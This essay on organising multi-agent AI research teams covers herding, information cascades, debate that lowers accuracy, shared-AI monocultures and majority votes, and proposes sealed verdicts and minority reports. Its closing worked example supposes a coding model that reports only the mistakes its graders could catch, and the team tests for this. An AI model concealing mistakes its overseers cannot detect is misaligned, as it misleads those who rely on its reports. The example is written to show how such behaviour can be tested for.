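A curator can give a neglected agenda its own agents and budget and still lose it if the agents start reading everyone else's results, or if someone merges their verdicts into one recommendation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which analysed over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, found that larger groups and denser communication made agents converge too early. It attributes this more to how the agents interact than to weaknesses in the models. An organiser can therefore address it by changing the rules for sharing and voting, which is easier than changing the models.

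### How sharing results can end the search too early

Sharing can do harm even when every result is honest and everyone reasons well. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

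Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates of the probability that it is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody will then test the new treatment, and nobody will discover the mistake, because researchers learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one. If the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance that both tests will come out against it.

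If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the chance at 56% and run another test. That test would have had a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, in which case the researcher would have stayed above 50% even after hearing about the colleague's bad result.

Zollman also simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each. In some groups everyone saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a circle and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The circles were more likely to settle on the better treatment because misleading results didn't spread as easily, but they took much longer because accurate ones also spread more slowly. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer links were generally more reliable.

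This failure occurs in the model even though the researchers share data and never defer to one another's opinions. Telling AI agents to share data without conclusions therefore can't prevent it, though doing so is useful for another reason. Preventing it requires someone to keep testing the option that currently looks worse.

### When slower sharing is worth the wait

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model more widely and shows that the effect holds only under a narrow range of conditions. In Zollman's version, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

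The circle's advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time and the circle 100% of the time. The circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are very similar, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that data are scarcest in these situations, so withholding them seems odd. They would rather let everyone see all the data, and either have some researchers keep testing the less promising theory or require a minimum amount of data before anyone drops it.

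Alignment research includes both easy and hard problems in this sense. If one training method clearly beats another in the first experiment, agents gain nothing by hiding that result from each other. If the difference is small and each run is noisy, early bad luck could end a promising line of work. Even a team of a thousand agents isn't protected if they all use the same flawed test, because they will all get the same misleading result. An organiser should therefore count independent sources of data instead of agents.

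### When agents share conclusions

Sharing conclusions creates a different problem, which economists call an information cascade. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people who each secretly draw three marbles from a bag, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three say red, and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the second speaker's announcement makes red more likely. The third would have said red almost regardless of what they drew. The fourth therefore says red, and so does everyone after. A hundred people can agree based on only two or three draws. If they had shown their marbles, they would probably have got the right answer.

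Language models can also herd. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 populations of models made recommendations after seeing earlier ones. The experiment ran eight separate "worlds" at each level of influence to see how far they drifted from independent judgment and from one another. An organiser can use the same design by giving one question to several isolated teams. If each team reaches a firm consensus but their answers differ, early luck probably decided the outcome.

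Debate doesn't reliably protect a correct minority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put three small, older models into ten different groups of three and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. In the worst case, the accuracy of one Llama and two Mistral models on general-knowledge questions fell from 40% to 28%. Groups with one model of each kind improved on two of the three tests.

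More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and models gave up right answers most often when no other model agreed with them. Telling the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff didn't help. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups where only a minority started with the right answer, with losses of 46% to 51%. The models in Qian's debates held to their answers much more firmly, but they were answering survey questions that had no right answer.

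*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that debate among identical agents leaves the expected chance of a correct answer unchanged. In the proof's model, each agent shifts its belief towards the answers it sees. Because those answers come from agents just like it, they favour the truth about as often as its existing belief would suggest, so its belief in the correct answer stays the same on average. Zhu and colleagues got better results on six sets of questions by picking more varied opening answers and by training agents to state and use calibrated confidence. The first method is easy to copy, but the second requires questions with known answers, so agents trained this way may still be badly calibrated on disputed alignment questions.

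Limiting communication can't create differences among agents that already make the same choices. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents worked on improving a model, and within an hour each had chosen the same public dataset as its main source. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. At hour 36, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on this dataset and tried two alternatives, but both scored lower, so it dropped them. By the fourth day, all four were refining one model.

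### When every researcher asks the same AI

Researchers can also become more alike without talking to each other if they all consult the same AI system. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, Cognitive Science Society, 2025) simulates this with 100 researchers, each of whom has an approach made up of 20 yes-or-no choices about methods, tools and assumptions. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a researcher who changes one choice at a time can get stuck on a decent approach and never reach a much better one.

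On each turn, a researcher may copy a more successful colleague, ask the AI or change one choice at random. The AI advises on only four of the 20 choices. A generic AI suggests the choices of one of the most successful researchers, while a personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four choices and suggests the one that best fits the person asking. Researchers accept a suggestion only if it improves their approach. Asking the AI replaces some learning from colleagues in one version of the model and some of the researcher's own exploration in the other.

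The generic AI quickly made the researchers' approaches similar, and they ended up with worse ones. Personalisation helped when researchers used the AI 25% of the time they could. At 75%, the group with personalised AI also settled too early, and the best results came from a mixed group in which only half the researchers had access. In the version where the AI replaced exploration, even a group without AI did better than one where everybody had personalised AI.

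This is because the AI's suggestions are very useful at first but soon stop improving anything, while each query still uses up a turn. In that second version, researchers at the high rate spend about 56% of their turns asking the AI and 19% exploring. At the low rate, these figures are reversed. When each choice depends on ten others instead of five, however, frequent use of personalised AI remains helpful.

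Researchers in this model always know how good their approach is, and the personalised AI always finds the best of its 16 combinations. Neither assumption holds in alignment research. A language model that adapts its tone or examples to each user but recommends the same experiment to all of them would count as generic AI in this model. The success of the mixed group seems the most likely result to carry over. An organiser whose agents all use one literature assistant or planning model could have half of them work without it and see whether they find anything that the others miss.

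### What a majority vote discards

Even if agents keep their different views until the end, a vote can discard those views. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

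These percentages imply that the vote got 48 questions wrong, and that on 43 of them at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted. Correlated errors made this more likely. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a model with the right answer often faced a majority that agreed on one wrong answer.

The 98.4% doesn't measure what the group collectively knows, because 15 models guessing at random would do just as well. The chance that at least one of them picked the right option would be 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%. Reaching 98.4% in practice would require a way to pick out the right answer each time. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, so one correct model in 15 is enough there. A lawyer can look up the relevant statute, but there is no way yet to check the answers to many disputed questions about alignment.

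The comparison with the best single model also depends on an answer key, because without one nobody could be certain which model was best. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so the vote was about ten points better than picking a model at random. An organiser could choose a model by its record on similar questions, and in this study the strongest models did lead in most areas of law. But it is unclear what record would show which model best judges an unsettled conceptual dispute.

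When there is no answer key, it is reasonable to act on the majority's verdict for now, but minority answers are worth keeping in case a way to check them appears. Some of them will be random guesses, so a minority answer should be kept only if it comes with a prediction or an argument that could later distinguish it from a guess.

### A procedure for sharing and deciding

The following procedure combines these lessons. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

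1. **Sealed first verdicts.** Each agent studies the question alone, then submits a probability, its main reason and the experiment it would run next. The organiser opens the verdicts only when all of them are in. This stops a cascade from starting and makes it possible to see later who changed their mind.
2. **Delayed sharing.** The agents work separately and exchange results at set times. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites research in which intermittent communication did better than constant contact because it restored independent exploration. If one large experiment would settle the question, no delay is needed. Agents should always report bugs in shared code and signs of danger at once. Agents with their own directions may also need less delay, since those in the weak-to-strong experiment stayed spread out despite a shared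 forum.
3. **Sharing all data but no conclusions.** Agents publish their raw results, code and failed runs, and everyone interprets them independently. In conceptual work, where there may be no data, they can share arguments without saying who supports them or how many do.
4. **Minority reports.** Anyone who still disagrees after seeing the data writes a page that names a result they expect and the majority doesn't, with a date for checking it. A report on a conceptual question can instead name an objection that its author thinks the majority won't be able to answer by that date.
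5. **Separate votes on what to believe and what to keep testing.** The first vote records every probability, because an average would hide a split. In the second, an experiment needs only a few supporters, such as two out of nine, as long as the budget allows it. This keeps someone testing the option that most of the group thinks is worse.

| Step | Cost in speed | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
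| Sealed first verdicts | Several agents do the same reading, which may take a few hours | The verdicts and proposed experiments are nearly identical before anyone has shared anything |
| Delayed sharing | Useful results wait, and agents repeat one another's failed experiments | Every agent switches to the leading method as soon as results are shared |
| All data, no conclusions | Every agent has to analyse the results, which can take longer than reading a summary | Agents cite one another's interpretations, or nobody opens the raw results |
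| Minority reports | About a day to write, plus the time for the review | Review dates pass unnoticed, or both sides say that the result supports them |
| Separate votes | A second vote, and a wait if the test has to finish before the main work starts | The experiments chosen are always the ones the majority would have run anyway |

Unlike the other failures, identical sealed verdicts can't be fixed by better rules for sharing. The organiser needs different models, reading lists or people. Verdicts can also agree because the question is easy, and a few people with unpopular views could help check whether it is.

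People should cast the final votes where they can, using the agents' verdicts as advice.

### From sealed verdicts to a funding decision

Suppose a team has trained a coding model to report its own mistakes. It reports 90% of the mistakes it notices, but only for the kinds of mistake that the graders knew how to find during training. Most of the team thinks the model has learned to be candid. A minority suspects that it has learned which mistakes get caught. The team has to decide whether to spend $200,000 applying the method to its next large model. That money would be wasted if the method doesn't work for other kinds of mistake.

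The organiser asks nine agents how likely the model is to report at least 80% of the mistakes it notices, counting only the kind that the graders used to miss. In their sealed verdicts, seven agents give probabilities between 60% and 90%, and two give 20% and 30%. The median is 80%. A simple vote at this point would approve the spending by seven to two.

The agents then work separately for three days. Most run more tests on familiar mistakes, where the model again does well. One of the dissenters plants 50 mistakes of a kind the graders used to miss, and the model reports only 31.

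When the agents share their data, the dissenter doesn't add a conclusion. An agent on the other side reads the raw logs and finds that in eight of the 19 unreported cases, the model apparently never noticed the mistake. Without those eight, the model reported 31 of 42 mistakes, or 74%. With so few cases, the true rate could still be above 80%. A summary such as "the model hides mistakes" or "the method works" would have left this out.

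In a second round of private verdicts, the seven supporters give probabilities between 60% and 75%, and the two dissenters give 30% and 35%. The median is now 65%. The dissenters write a minority report predicting that, in a larger test, the model will report fewer than 75% of the 400 mistakes it notices. They give this a 55% chance, while the supporters give it about 15%. The test would cost $10,000, and the report sets a review for two weeks later.

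The vote on whether the method will carry over is still seven to two in favour. But if all seven supporters run on one company's model and both dissenters run on another's, the organiser should treat the result as closer to a one-to-one split.

Even the most confident supporter has a good reason to back the dissenters' experiment. That agent gives the method a 25% chance of failing. If the test would reveal a failure, running it costs $10,000 and saves an expected $50,000, which is 25% of $200,000. Leaving aside the delay and the chance that the test misleads, it would cover its cost as long as the method had at least a 5% chance of failing. The same kind of calculation justified giving a long shot some of the labour in the earlier example of two agendas.

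The people in charge therefore fund the $10,000 test and hold back the $200,000 until the review. They also write down what each result will mean:

- If the model reports at least 80%, they release the money, and the dissenters need new evidence or a new argument to get further support.
- If it reports fewer than 75%, they keep the money and send the method back for redesign.
- If the result falls in between, the dissenters' prediction has failed but so has the method's target. The money stays on hold while the agents study the new data and submit fresh sealed verdicts.

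With 400 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a result close to either threshold would justify running a few hundred more cases before anyone acts on it. If the loss from a two-week delay would exceed the expected saving, the team should start the main work immediately and run the test alongside it, with the same review date.
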